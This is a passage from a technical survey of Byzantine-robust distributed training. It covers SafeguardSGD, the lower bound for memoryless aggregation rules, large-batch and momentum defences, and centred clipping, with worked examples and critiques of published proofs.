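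Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the tangent inequality fails and the inner product can be zero or negative where the loss is high. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also found a practical attack that breaks ByzantineSGD on a neural network. Its thresholds allow for the noise of an entire run, and an attacker can use that whole allowance at once. In their test, four of ten workers were honest except during five consecutive epochs (passes over the training data), when they multiplied their gradients by −5. Their totals stayed within the range of an honest worker's. When the attack began in the first 75 epochs, the network's weights overflowed within one epoch. When it began after the second of two cuts in the step size, accuracy fell to 11% within two epochs and never recovered above 40%.

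### SafeguardSGD

Allen-Zhu and colleagues published SafeguardSGD in 2020. The server drops the scalar total and keeps two vector totals for each worker, one over a short window of T₀ rounds and one over a longer window of T₁ rounds. It resets each total to zero when its window ends, which limits the allowance. In every round, it finds a median worker for each window and removes any worker whose total is more than twice the threshold away from the median worker's. The thresholds are proportional to √T₀ and √T₁, up to logarithmic factors. In the basic version, removal is permanent.

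In the theory, T₀ is roughly 1/η rounds, long enough for the loss to fall noticeably where the gradient is large. The longer window, T₁, gives the model time to leave a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction. If that curvature is √ε, leaving takes on the order of 1/(η√ε) rounds, so T₁ is set to that length. One window is enough if the goal is only to reach a small gradient.

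Without convexity, the harm in round t depends on ⟨∇f(xₜ), eₜ⟩, where eₜ is now the error in the combined gradient. The server cannot measure this either, because it does not know the true gradient. Other methods give it a reference. Allen-Zhu and colleagues discuss one that relies on a worker known to be honest. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) gives the server a small clean dataset, which it uses to keep a running reputation score for each worker.

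SafeguardSGD needs neither. Within a window, the gradient at xₜ is the gradient at the window's start plus a change roughly proportional to how far the model has moved. The starting gradient multiplies the sum of the errors. The model's movement includes −η times the sum of earlier errors, so the change in gradient produces products ⟨eₛ, eₜ⟩ of errors from different rounds. These products also appear in the squared length of e₁ + … + e_T, so if the server keeps that length small, it also keeps the harm small.

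Byzantine workers that the server still trusts can cause an error of about δM in any single round, but the thresholds limit their total error over T rounds to about δM√T, up to a logarithmic factor. Without the filter, the total could reach δMT. Attackers can still coordinate their errors across rounds, but the filter will remove them if the total grows much larger than random errors would produce.

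For reaching a gradient of length ε, the resulting bound on the number of rounds is proportional to

(δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴.

The 1/n term comes from the honest workers' noise and the δ² term from the attackers. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, both terms are 0.04, so the attackers double the bound. If ten of the 25 are Byzantine, the bound is five times what it would be with none. Guaranteeing an approximate local minimum, rather than just a small gradient, increases the bound by a factor of d and requires the server to add random noise to its updates.

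### Tests on image classifiers

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Four of the ten workers were Byzantine. Training lasted 140 epochs, and the reported accuracy is the best of three runs with different initial step sizes. In every test, the windows were one epoch (500 rounds) and six epochs (3,000 rounds) long. For comparison, they ran Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Zeno, a filter in which the server tests each gradient on a small sample of data. With only the honest workers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.7%.

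| What the four attackers sent | SafeguardSGD, two windows | Best of the four other rules |
|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough, z = 0.3 | 91.8% | 33.4% (Zeno) |
| Their gradient times −1 | 92.1% | 59.7% (geometric median) |
| Gradients from wrongly labelled data | 92.4% | 91.7% (Zeno) |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 77.3% (Zeno) |
| Their gradient times −0.6 | 89.3% | 74.5% (Zeno) |
| Their gradient times −0.7 | 92.1% | 33.4% (Zeno) |

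Krum cannot tolerate four attackers among ten workers, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tested it with three. Its accuracy was then 70.9% against gradients multiplied by −1, but still only 22.4% against A Little Is Enough. Plain averaging with four attackers reached 81.4% against gradients multiplied by −1, better than any of the four rules.

Against A Little Is Enough, SafeguardSGD removed all four attackers within 150 rounds. At round 100, the totals of any two honest workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while an honest worker's total and a Byzantine worker's were at least 12.5 apart. The √t argument predicts this gap quite well. Two honest totals should differ by σ√(2t), or about 14σ. An attacker's total has little noise relative to the honest average but has drifted from it by 0.3σt, or 30σ. Combined with the honest total's own noise of 10σ, this puts the two √(30² + 10²)σ ≈ 32σ apart.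 That is 2.2 times the distance between honest totals, and the measured 12.5 is also about 2.2 times the middle of the 5.3 to 6.3 range.

In another run, the attackers behaved honestly for half an epoch before attacking. Until then, each worker's distance from the median grew roughly as √t, whether the worker was honest or Byzantine. Once the attack began, the distance grew linearly for the Byzantine workers, and the server soon caught them. In the tests where attackers used wrong labels or sent old gradients, the server removed none of them, but accuracy did not suffer.

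The last two attacks in the table were tailored to SafeguardSGD. Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose the factor −0.6 because it did not trigger the filter. The server removed no workers, and accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 points on CIFAR-100, from 68% to 60%. The damage is limited because six honest gradients and four multiplied by −0.6 average to (6 − 2.4)/10, or 0.36, times the honest gradient, which keeps the update in the same direction.

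At −0.7 the attack was stronger but did less harm, because the server caught some of the attackers. With two windows, the server removed one, two and four attackers in the three runs on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it removed two in each run and reached 64.9%. A version with a single three-epoch window caught one attacker in three runs and reached 59.8%.

Permanently removing a worker is wasteful if it breaks down for ten epochs and then recovers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the server readmits everyone at the end of each long window. Their proof still applies because it only requires the same workers to remain Byzantine within a window, so different workers can be Byzantine in different windows. Accuracy stayed high against the A Little Is Enough attack. If the server again needs up to 150 rounds to catch the attackers, they are active for at most 5% of a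 3,000-round window.

### Objections

Karimireddy and colleagues considered both versions unsatisfactory. Permanent removal risks losing an honest worker's data for good, and readmission makes the result sensitive to the length of the window, because a bias has to cross the threshold before the window ends. With the earlier example's threshold of 3σ√t, a window of 500 rounds misses any constant bias below about 0.13σ, and a window of 3,000 rounds misses any below about 0.05σ. A longer window finds smaller biases, but Dorfman and colleagues found that relying on a longer history also makes a method more vulnerable to attackers who change identity.

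Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, used SafeguardSGD with windows of 10 and 30 rounds to train a fire detector on five workers. One worker sent its true gradient multiplied by 1 − a. The server removed it after 28 rounds at a = 0.3, about 17 at a = 0.5 and 10 at a = 0.8. The product of a and the number of rounds is between about 8 and 8.5 each time, as expected if the deviation grows linearly towards a fixed threshold. At that rate, removal at a = 0.2 would take about 42 rounds, longer than either window, which would explain why the server never removed the attacker.

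Argyrou and colleagues attribute the miss to a drift so small that it looks like honest variation, but the length of the window alone may explain it. The missed attacks changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Even at a = 0.5, though, the model was only 0.07 points better under SafeguardSGD than under Krum, so the test is more informative about how well SafeguardSGD detects attacks than about how well it protects the model.

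Karimireddy and colleagues also object that SafeguardSGD updates the model with a round's gradients before excluding the workers that failed the test, so every attacker gets at least one message through. In their experiment, four of ten workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. The server removed the attackers after one round, but the model could no longer recover. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that Byzantine messages also lie within M of the true gradient. Allen-Zhu and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the server could easily add a test for larger messages. ByzantineSGD applies such a test before the update.

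Karimireddy and colleagues also objected that the thresholds had been tuned separately for each attack, which does not protect against an attacker who waits until the tuning is finished. The first version of the paper did tune them this way. In the final version, the server calculates the thresholds in each round from the distances between the workers' totals, using the same constants in all experiments.

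The most serious objection is to the assumption that honest noise never exceeds M, which excludes even Gaussian noise because it has no upper limit. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if the probability that the noise exceeds s is at most 2exp(−s²/2M²), but they omit the proof. Alistarh and colleagues point out that Gaussian-like noise is very unlikely to exceed a multiple of M√log(nT) at any time in a run, and leave weaker assumptions for future work.

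Neither remark covers noise that is occasionally enormous and bounded only in variance, which Karimireddy and colleagues believe is common in deep learning. A single unlucky sample can then move an honest worker's total far from the others. In the example with 25 workers, 10,000 rounds and a 1% risk, bounded noise keeps every honest total within 8.9M√T of the true sum. If only the variance is known, the version of Chebyshev's inequality for running sums gives a bound of 50σ√T. Even if M were as small as σ, the thresholds would have to be five to six times as loose, and the server would need a run about 30 times as long to find the same bias.

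## 2020 to 2021: the proof that memoryless methods cannot converge

The records that ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD keep for each worker have drawbacks, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that filtering each round separately is not enough. For any rule that combines only the messages of one round, there is a simple problem on which the error stays above a fixed level no matter how long the server trains.

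### Shuffling the workers

After t rounds, the server has received a table of gradients with one column for each worker and one row for each round. Write gᵢ,ₛ for the entry of worker i in round s, which can be any vector if the worker is Byzantine. A training method ALG turns this table into a model. Karimireddy and colleagues call it permutation-invariant if, for every choice of permutations π₁, …, πₜ of the workers,

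ALG(all gᵢ,ₛ) = ALG(all gᵢ,ₛ with row s reordered by πₛ).

In other words, someone could shuffle every row of the table separately and the server would still end up with the same model.

Because the workers are shuffled separately in each round, permutation invariance requires more than treating all workers alike. Most methods do treat them alike, so swapping workers 3 and 7 for the whole run does not change the result. A permutation-invariant method must also give the same result if they are swapped only in round 12. ByzantineSGD fails this test because the swap moves a gradient from one worker's running total to another's.

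Memoryless rules such as the median and Krum are permutation-invariant. Shuffling the first round's gradients among the workers leaves the first update unchanged, so the second round starts from the same model, and the same argument applies to every later round. Karimireddy and colleagues state that every memoryless method is permutation-invariant, which is very nearly true. One exception is a server that always follows worker 1, which needs no memory but is safe only if worker 1 is honest.

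A server can keep information from earlier rounds and still be permutation-invariant, as long as it does not keep a separate record for each worker. The theorem therefore applies to a server that keeps a running average of its own combined gradients. It also applies to centred clipping, which shortens each message's deviation from a reference point, usually the previous round's aggregate, before averaging. When Karimireddy and colleagues ran the A Little Is Enough attack against an image classifier on CIFAR-10, centred clipping without per-worker records lost a good deal of accuracy, as did the older rules.

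### The theorem

Take any permutation-invariant method, any curvature μ > 0 and any number of rounds T, and suppose that δn ≥ 4(1 + log T). Then there is a μ-strongly convex problem (one whose loss curves upwards at least as steeply as μx²/2) on which the method's expected excess loss after T rounds is at least of order

δσ²/μ.

The bound does not depend on T, so longer training does not reduce the excess loss, and neither does a smaller step size. The excess is larger on flatter problems, as it was with the constant bias b, where it was b²/(2μ). Substituting a bias of order σ√δ into that formula gives an excess of the same order as the bound.

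### Two worlds with the same messages

The proof compares two training runs, each with a single parameter x. Every worker is honest in the first run, and a fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine in the second. The server receives the same messages in both runs, even though the best value of x differs between them.

In the honest world, a worker's gradient is usually μx, but with a small probability p it is the outlier μx − σ/√p. The average gradient is μx − σ√p, and the variance is (1 − p)σ², which is within the allowed limit. The loss with this average gradient is μx²/2 − σ√p·x, and its minimum is at x = σ√p/μ.

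In the attacked world, honest workers have no noise and always send μx. The loss is μx²/2, with its minimum at 0. In each round, the Byzantine workers draw a random number C from the distribution of the number of outliers in the honest world. C of them send μx − σ/√p, and the others send μx. They can do this without spying on anyone.

As long as C never exceeds δn, each round of the attacked world contains the same messages as an honest round, in a different order. A permutation-invariant method must therefore produce the same x in both worlds, although the two minima are σ√p/μ apart. The best compromise is the midpoint, where the excess loss is pσ²/(8μ) in each world. Karimireddy and colleagues set p = δ/6, so the number of Byzantine workers is six times the average number of outliers. They prove that the worlds match in every round with probability at least one half, which gives a lower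 bound of δσ²/(96μ).

Suppose there are 200 workers, 40 of them Byzantine in the attacked world, and training lasts 1,000 rounds. Then δ = 0.2, p = 1/30 and an outlier lies about 5.5σ from the usual message. The condition on n holds because δn = 40 is greater than 4(1 + log 1000), which is about 31.6.

| | Honest world | Attacked world |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers per round, on average | 6.7 | 6.7 |
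| Outliers from each honest worker over the run | about 33 | 0 |
| Outliers from each Byzantine worker over the run | no such workers | about 167 |
| Best value of x | 0.18σ/μ | 0 |

The median ignores the outliers and settles at 0, which is right only in the attacked world. The plain average includes them and settles near 0.18σ/μ, which is right only in the honest world. Without attackers, 200,000 messages would normally determine the average gradient to within about 0.002σ. Here, more rounds do not help because every round is ambiguous in the same way.

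A server that keeps a record for each worker can resolve it quickly. After 30 rounds of the honest world, about 72 of the 200 workers will not yet have sent an outlier. In the attacked world at least 160 will not have, however the Byzantine workers divide the task among themselves. By the end of the run, the running total of a typical Byzantine worker is about 910σ away from an honest worker's, far beyond a threshold of 3σ√t, which is then 95σ. (All this supposes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If attackers could pass the role around freely, the records would match too.)

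The attack in this proof is time-coupled because every outlier pushes x in the same direction. If the attackers chose this direction at random in each round, their messages would no longer match those of the honest world.

Unbalanced data can produce something like the honest world, though that world may look contrived. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. None of the 16 workers was Byzantine, and each computed its gradient from a single image. Gradients from the rare classes were the outliers. The median, the geometric median and Krum ignored them, and accuracy stopped at about 75%, the share of the two most common classes.

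### Two slips in the published proof

The proof has to show that the number of outliers stays below δn in every round. It uses a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a count of independent events goes far above its average. With γ = max(2, 2(1 + log T)/(np)), the count exceeds (1 + γ)np in a given round with probability at most 1/(2T). The probability that this happens in at least one of the T rounds is therefore at most one half.

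This is useful only if (1 + γ)np ≤ δn, but the published proof has the inequality the wrong way round, as (1 + γ)np ≥ δn. The correct version follows from the same assumptions. If γ = 2, the left side is 3np, or δn/2. Otherwise it is np + 2(1 + log T), which is at most δn/6 + δn/2 = 2δn/3. In the example, the left side is 22.5, well below the 40 Byzantine workers available. The Chernoff bound is very conservative here, since the actual chance that 40 workers are too few in any of 1,000 rounds is less than one in 10¹⁴.

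The published proof's other slip is that the false outliers have size σ/√δ in the attacked world, while the real ones have size σ/√p in the honest world. In the example these are 2.2σ and 5.5σ, so the server could tell the worlds apart from a single outlier. Byzantine workers can send any value, so they can send the larger one. With both corrections, the proof works and the theorem holds as stated.

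### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues shows only that attackers can prevent any rule that ignores history from converging to the best model. In both worlds the model can still settle at a fixed distance from the best one. This is a weaker result than the claim in their introduction that attackers can make any such rule "eventually diverge".

The lower bound is also a worst-case result. Each memoryless method does badly in at least one of the two worlds, but it may do perfectly in the other, as the median and the plain average do. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) explicitly does not claim that all memoryless algorithms fail on every problem. It describes the lower bound as a result about workers with unequal data, but the bound does not need unequal data, because all honest workers in each world share the same loss.

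The theorem depends on noise. If σ = 0 and the workers hold the same data, all honest messages are identical, and the server can pick the vector that most workers sent. The theorem also assumes that the server has no information beyond what the workers send. A server with its own clean data could test which direction reduces the loss.

The noise need not contain rare outliers, though. Suppose the server knows that honest noise is normally distributed, and that on average a tenth of the 200 messages in each round are false. Two normal distributions whose means are 0.28σ apart differ in only about 11% of their mass. In this version, Byzantine workers are present in both cases and can fill in that difference, so the mixture of messages is the same whether the average gradient is 0 or 0.28σ. When δ is small, the gap they can hide is proportional to δ rather than √δ, so normally distributed noise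 lowers the error but does not remove it.

The condition δn ≥ 4(1 + log T) is stricter than the argument requires. It calls for at least 41 Byzantine workers at T = 10,000. Many experiments in this field use 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and do not meet the condition for two or more rounds. Even so, with p = 1/30, five Byzantine workers out of 25 can supply every outlier for 1,000 rounds with a probability of about 87%.

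For a poor aggregation rule, the error can be much larger than δσ²/μ. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, studied rules whose robustness coefficient is at most κ. They proved that, on equal data and without averaging over time, the excess loss after enough training is at most of order κσ²/μ. They also proved that it can be that large, but they did so with a rule constructed to err in the same direction every time, so the result does not show that Krum or the median does as badly as its coefficient allows.

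### Large batches as a substitute for memory

The σ² in the theorem is the variance of the message a worker sends. If each worker averages m samples first, the variance falls to σ²/m and the lower bound to δσ²/(mμ).

Suppose each batch in the example contains m = 100 samples. In the honest world, 97% of batches contain at least one outlier, so the messages cluster around μx − 0.18σ with a spread of about 0.1σ. In the attacked world, the 160 honest workers still send exactly μx. The median is therefore close to the right answer in both worlds. Attackers could design a new pair of worlds around the smaller variance, but the two minima would be only a tenth as far apart, and the excess loss would be a hundredth as large. A large batch works, as a record does, because it combines many samples that the server knows came from one worker.

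Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, proved a matching guarantee for a wider class of problems, including games where one player minimises what another maximises. With robust aggregation alone, their bound on the squared distance from the solution contains a term of order δσ²/μ² that smaller steps do not reduce. Reducing the squared distance to ε requires batches of order δσ²/(μ²ε), so halving the distance requires batches four times as large.

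Ruan and colleagues tested the effect of noise on MNIST with 17 workers and no attackers. When each worker used one image per round, robust rules did much worse than plain averaging unless the workers averaged their gradients over time. With batches of 64, averaging over time made almost no difference. The comparison is confounded because the workers held similar data in the single-image test and very different data in the large-batch test.

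The cost of large batches depends on how the server uses them. The estimate by Dorfman and colleagues of T² gradient evaluations per worker assumes that training keeps its usual number of rounds. For a convex loss, their bound on the excess is

D²/(2ηT) + ηV² + Db,

where D is the width of the region the model may move in, V² the variance of the combined gradient and b its bias. With a suitable step size, the first two terms shrink as 1/√T. The bias is of order σ√(δ/m), and for it to shrink as fast, m must grow in proportion to T. A run of 1,000 rounds would then take on the order of a million gradient evaluations per worker, where an ordinary run takes a thousand.

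A server can instead take far fewer steps, each with an enormous batch. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) analysed such a method for strongly convex losses in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. It uses Nesterov's acceleration, which extrapolates from earlier steps so that fewer are needed. In one version, the server remembers its own earlier aggregates but nothing about individual workers. If the workers hold the same data, this version can still make the gradient as small as desired. Bringing the gradient's length below ε requires batches that grow as σ²/ε², but the number of rounds grows only as log(1/ε).

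The formulas of Shi and colleagues give 12 rounds with batches of 6,480 for a loss with equal curvature in every direction, 200 workers with δ = 0.2, the best possible aggregation rule, a starting gradient of length σ and a target of 0.1σ. The total number of gradients is within a logarithmic factor of the fewest possible for methods that must work with any rule of the same robustness. A refinement that doubles the batch size in stages removes that factor. Large batches are therefore not always wasteful, but this result is for strongly convex losses, and training a neural network usually takes many more than 12 steps.

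Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied the trade-off between batch size and number of updates for non-convex losses with a fixed budget of gradients. They minimised a known bound on the average squared gradient and found that the best batch size grows as the cube root of the budget. With eight times the budget, a server should double the batch and run four times as many rounds. The best batch size also rises with δ, increasing by a factor of about 1.6 from 10% to 20% Byzantine workers when there are many workers. The bound is for a method that already averages over time, so the result applies to large batches used in addition to memory. They also found that existing robust methods lost accuracy with large batches even when nobody attacked.

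Dorfman and colleagues reduced the cost from T² to about T log T by using large batches only occasionally. In each round, the server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Honest workers send gradients averaged over 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J samples. The server applies its robust rule to each batch size separately, and if a(N) is the result for batches of N, it updates the model with

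a(1) + 2^J · [a(2^J) − a(2^(J−1))].

If 2^J exceeds T, it uses a(1) alone. The factor 2^J offsets the probability of drawing J, so averaging over J cancels the terms in pairs, leaving only the aggregate for the largest batch. With T = 1,000, the largest batch is 512, so the update has the small bias of a batch that size, although a worker computes only 14.5 gradients per round on average.

In return, single updates are noisier, because the server multiplies a difference by a large number whenever J is large. This trade is worthwhile because independent noise does less harm than bias. But the pairs cancel only if the Byzantine workers distort a batch of a given size, say 64, in the same way whether it is the larger or the smaller batch in its pair. Attackers who know J could push the two aggregates in opposite directions.

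There are other ways around the theorem. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) lists random checks of the workers' computations, redundant computation and reputation scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with the first use of variance reduction against Byzantine workers, in 2020. In their method, each honest worker stores an old gradient for every item in its dataset and uses these to cancel much of the sampling noise before it sends anything. Karimireddy and colleagues instead had each worker send a running average of its own gradients, known as worker momentum, which requires neither stored gradients nor large batches.

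## 2020 to 2022: averaging each worker's gradients over time

Momentum is a standard way to speed up gradient descent. In distributed training, the server usually keeps a running average of its updates and moves the model along that average. With worker momentum, each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients instead. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tested worker momentum as a defence against the two attacks of 2019. A year later, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with worker momentum converges whatever a fixed group of Byzantine workers sends, as long as the group is small enough for the aggregation rule.

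### What each worker sends

Every worker starts with mᵢ = 0. Once worker i has computed its stochastic gradient gᵢ, the round continues as follows:

1. The worker updates its running average, mᵢ ← βmᵢ + αgᵢ, where α = 1 − β.
2. It sends mᵢ to the server in place of gᵢ.
3. The server combines the n messages with a robust aggregation rule and takes a step of size η against the result.

A gradient that is k rounds old has weight αβᵏ in the message. At β = 0.9, the latest gradient counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, the next for 8.1%, and so on. After enough rounds the weights add up to almost exactly 1, so a bias that is the same in every gradient passes into the average at full size. The noise is independent from round to round, and its variance in the message is

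σ²(α² + α²β² + α²β⁴ + …) = σ²α/(2 − α).

| β | Noise in the message | Batch size with the same noise | Constant bias in the message | Average age of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 1 | b | 0 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.229σ | 19 | b | 9 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.071σ | 199 | b | 99 rounds |

(The same two numbers, 0.229 and 0.071, described how a model jitters under random perturbations at step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01. The calculation is the same: each round shrinks the old value a little and adds an independent kick.)

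Karimireddy and colleagues say the defence works because averaging reduces the noise in honest workers' gradients but not a time-coupled perturbation, which therefore becomes easy to detect. This is true of a worker that averages its gradients as instructed but computes them wrongly, for example because of a faulty chip. At β = 0.99, averaging raises the ratio of a constant bias of σ/10 to the noise in a message from 0.1 to 1.4.

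A deliberate attacker does not have to compute momentum. It can still apply A Little Is Enough to the honest messages, but momentum brings those messages closer together, so the attacker has to shift its own messages less to stay hidden among them. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the hidden bias is roughly 0.45σ per round without momentum, about 0.10σ at β = 0.9 and about 0.03σ at β = 0.99. On a loss of μx²/2, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the bias, so it falls by a factor of 19 at β = 0.9 and 199 at β = 0.99.

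With a fixed β, averaging reduces the error but does not eliminate it, because smaller steps do not remove even a bias of 0.03σ. To make the error vanish, the server has to bring β closer to 1 as the run gets longer.

Averaging also adds an error, because old gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model. If the true gradient falls by 0.001 per round, a message at β = 0.99 is about 0.1 too large, because its gradients are 99 rounds old on average. This error grows with β and disappears once the model stops changing. Smaller steps reduce it because the gradient then changes less between rounds.

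The server needs no memory and can apply the median or Krum to a single round's messages, because each message already contains its sender's history. The lower bound for memoryless methods therefore doesn't apply, since swapping two workers' gradients in one round changes both workers' later messages. In the example with 200 workers, β = 0.99 has much the same effect as large batches, and the median comes close to the right answer in both worlds.

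Averaging each worker's gradients over time needs no detection threshold and removes no workers, unlike the filters that keep a running total for each worker. A worker that breaks down and recovers becomes useful again once its bad gradients have faded from the average. However, Dorfman and colleagues note that a worker's messages still depend heavily on its earlier behaviour for about 1/α rounds after it turns honest. The proofs of convergence also assume that the same workers are Byzantine throughout.

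### Averaging before the filter

With plain averaging at the server, it makes no difference who keeps the running average, since the order of two averages does not matter. A robust rule discards or limits some of what it receives, so the order does matter. Suppose three honest workers send gradients for one parameter over three rounds, and each of them draws one rare but genuine outlier:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Median |
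|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Average over the rounds | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A server that takes the median in each round and then averages the medians gets 0. If each worker averages its own gradients first, the median is −1, which is correct. The order also matters under attack. If the server filters before averaging, attackers can hide within the full noise σ, and averaging does not remove any bias that gets through the filter.

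El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared the two arrangements on MNIST, with 51 workers and β set to 0.9, and on CIFAR-10, with 25 workers and β set to 0.99. On each dataset, they tested with almost a quarter and almost half of the workers Byzantine. The defences were Bulyan, the median and MultiKrum. The attackers either used A Little Is Enough with a shift of 1.5 standard deviations or sent −0.1 times the gradient. The researchers ran every combination five times.

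Moving the momentum to the workers raised accuracy in nearly all settings, by between 5% and 50% (apparently percentage points). The smallest gain was on MNIST with 24 Byzantine workers, and the largest was for the median on CIFAR-10 against A Little Is Enough, with five Byzantine workers. On MNIST with 12 Byzantine workers, A Little Is Enough reduced the maximum accuracy by about 15% when the server applied momentum, but by only 1% under Bulyan when the workers applied it.

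The exception was MultiKrum against the reversed gradient when almost half of the workers were Byzantine. A rough calculation for 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, suggests why. Ten of an attacker's 12 nearest neighbours are identical copies of its own message, so only its distances to two honest messages add to its score. If the gradient has length G and the noise in an honest message is s, an attacker's score is about 2(s² + 1.21G²) and an honest worker's is about 24s². The attackers score lower unless G is more than three times s.

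MultiKrum then averages the 12 best-scoring messages, 11 false and one honest. The gradient almost cancels in that average, where its coefficient is (1 − 1.1)/12, or about −0.008. Momentum therefore helps MultiKrum here only if it reduces the noise to below about a third of the gradient's length.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also measured whether honest messages were ever close enough together for the guarantees of 2017 and 2018 to apply. In 394 of the 400 runs under attack, they were not close enough in any round. In the other six, they were close enough in at most four of the 3,000 rounds. The ratio of the variance to the squared length of the gradient was often ten to a hundred times too large. Half of the 400 runs used worker momentum, so momentum improved accuracy without satisfying the conditions that were supposed to explain why robust rules work.

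Their theory considers the ratio of the noise in a message to the length of the average gradient in it. If the model moves in a straight line, successive gradients reinforce one another, so the average stays long while the noise shrinks. When the path bends, for instance near a minimum, old and new gradients partly cancel, and momentum can increase this ratio. In their runs, the path was straight for at most the first few dozen rounds, then alternated between straight and curved. They called worker momentum a "double-edged sword" and suggested, but did not test, moving the average back to the server whenever the path becomes too curved.

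### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues paired worker momentum with a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point r, by default the aggregate of the previous round, and computes

r + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − r) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − r‖).

The server leaves any message within a distance τ of the reference r unchanged. If a message is further away, the server shortens its deviation from r to τ but keeps the direction. For example, suppose there are five workers and a single parameter, with r = 1 and τ = 0.5. Four honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and a Byzantine worker sends −19. The server shortens the Byzantine worker's deviation from −20 to −0.5, then averages the five messages and gets 0.9. The honest workers' average is 1, and the plain average of all five messages is −3.

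The Byzantine workers can together move the result by at most δτ, however large their messages. A smaller τ lowers this limit, but it also shortens the deviations of honest workers with unusual samples, which biases the average. If ρ is the typical distance between two honest messages, this bias is at most of order ρ²/τ. The two errors balance when τ is about ρ/√δ, and each is then of order ρ√δ. No aggregation rule can guarantee a better order given only the variance of the honest messages.

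The server can also repeat the calculation within a round, using each result as the next reference. For δ ≤ 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after l passes the expected squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most

3(9.7δ)ˡ · (squared error of the first reference) + 4000δρ².

At δ = 0.1, the first term shrinks by only 3% per pass, and the second is 400ρ², an error 20 times the distance between two honest messages. They write that they did not try to optimise the constants. Their analysis of a single pass gives a much smaller error when the reference is already good. If the reference has a squared error of B², the result has a squared error of about δ(8B² + 22ρ²), which is 3ρ² for δ = 0.1 and B = ρ.

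Worker momentum helps with the reference too. Because the messages change slowly, the previous aggregate is usually close to the current honest average, and one pass is enough. (An attacker who gradually shifts the aggregate also shifts the reference, which some later attacks exploit.)

Centred clipping needs only one distance per worker, whereas Krum compares every pair of workers. It also keeps rare honest gradients. On the unbalanced version of MNIST, the imbalance did not impair centred clipping as it did the median and Krum.

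Choosing τ is a practical weakness of the method, because the proof sets it from ρ, which the server does not know. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, called this requirement impractical. They also criticised the limit on δ, since other rules tolerate almost half of the workers being Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues had already addressed the first point with an experiment. They tried τ = 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three and five passes, all without momentum, and found little difference in accuracy. They used τ = 100 in nearly all their other tests.

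A radius of 1,000 may never have shortened a message in that experiment. If so, the server was simply averaging the messages, which may explain much of why the rule works. With a large radius, the rule dilutes subtle false messages as a plain average does, but still limits enormous ones.

### Why training converges

The convergence theorem does not depend on centred clipping. Karimireddy and colleagues proved it for any rule whose expected squared error is at most cδρ², for some constant c, where ρ² now bounds the expected squared distance between two honest messages. The loss need not be convex, but its gradient may change by at most L times the distance the model moves. Averaged over T rounds, the expected squared gradient is then at most of order

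√(σ²(1/n + δ)/T),

with further factors that depend on c, L and the excess loss F at the start. The bound approaches zero as T grows, which is impossible for a memoryless method.

The proof splits the error in each update into two parts. The first, hₜ, is the difference between the average of the honest workers' messages and the true gradient. The second, aₜ, is the difference between the aggregate and that average.

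1. For small enough steps, the expected loss after an update is at most f(xₜ) − (η/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + η‖hₜ‖² + η‖aₜ‖². Training makes progress as long as both errors are small compared with the gradient.
2. Once the start of the run has faded from the averages, two honest messages have an expected squared distance of at most 2ασ². The aggregation rule therefore keeps ‖aₜ‖² below 2cδασ² on average, whatever the Byzantine workers send.
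3. The honest average contains leftover noise, which contributes a term of order ασ²/n to ‖hₜ‖², and it lags behind the model. The model moves η times the length of the aggregate in each round, and the gradients are about 1/α rounds old, so the lag is roughly Lη/α times that length. Setting α = 8Lη makes it about an eighth, which is small enough for the progress in step 1 to absorb.
4. Adding up all rounds bounds the average squared gradient by a multiple of F/(ηT) + ασ²(1/n + cδ). Since α = 8Lη, the second term is proportional to η and the first to 1/η. They balance when η is of order 1/√T.

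The step size and α therefore shrink together. If the server reduced η and left α alone, the term cδασ² would remain however long training lasted, and α = 1 is the memoryless case. If it reduced α alone, the messages would lag too far behind. (A remark after the theorem has both parameters growing with 1/n + δ. The theorem itself has them shrinking, as does the advice that follows the remark, to use smaller steps and more momentum when there are more attackers.)

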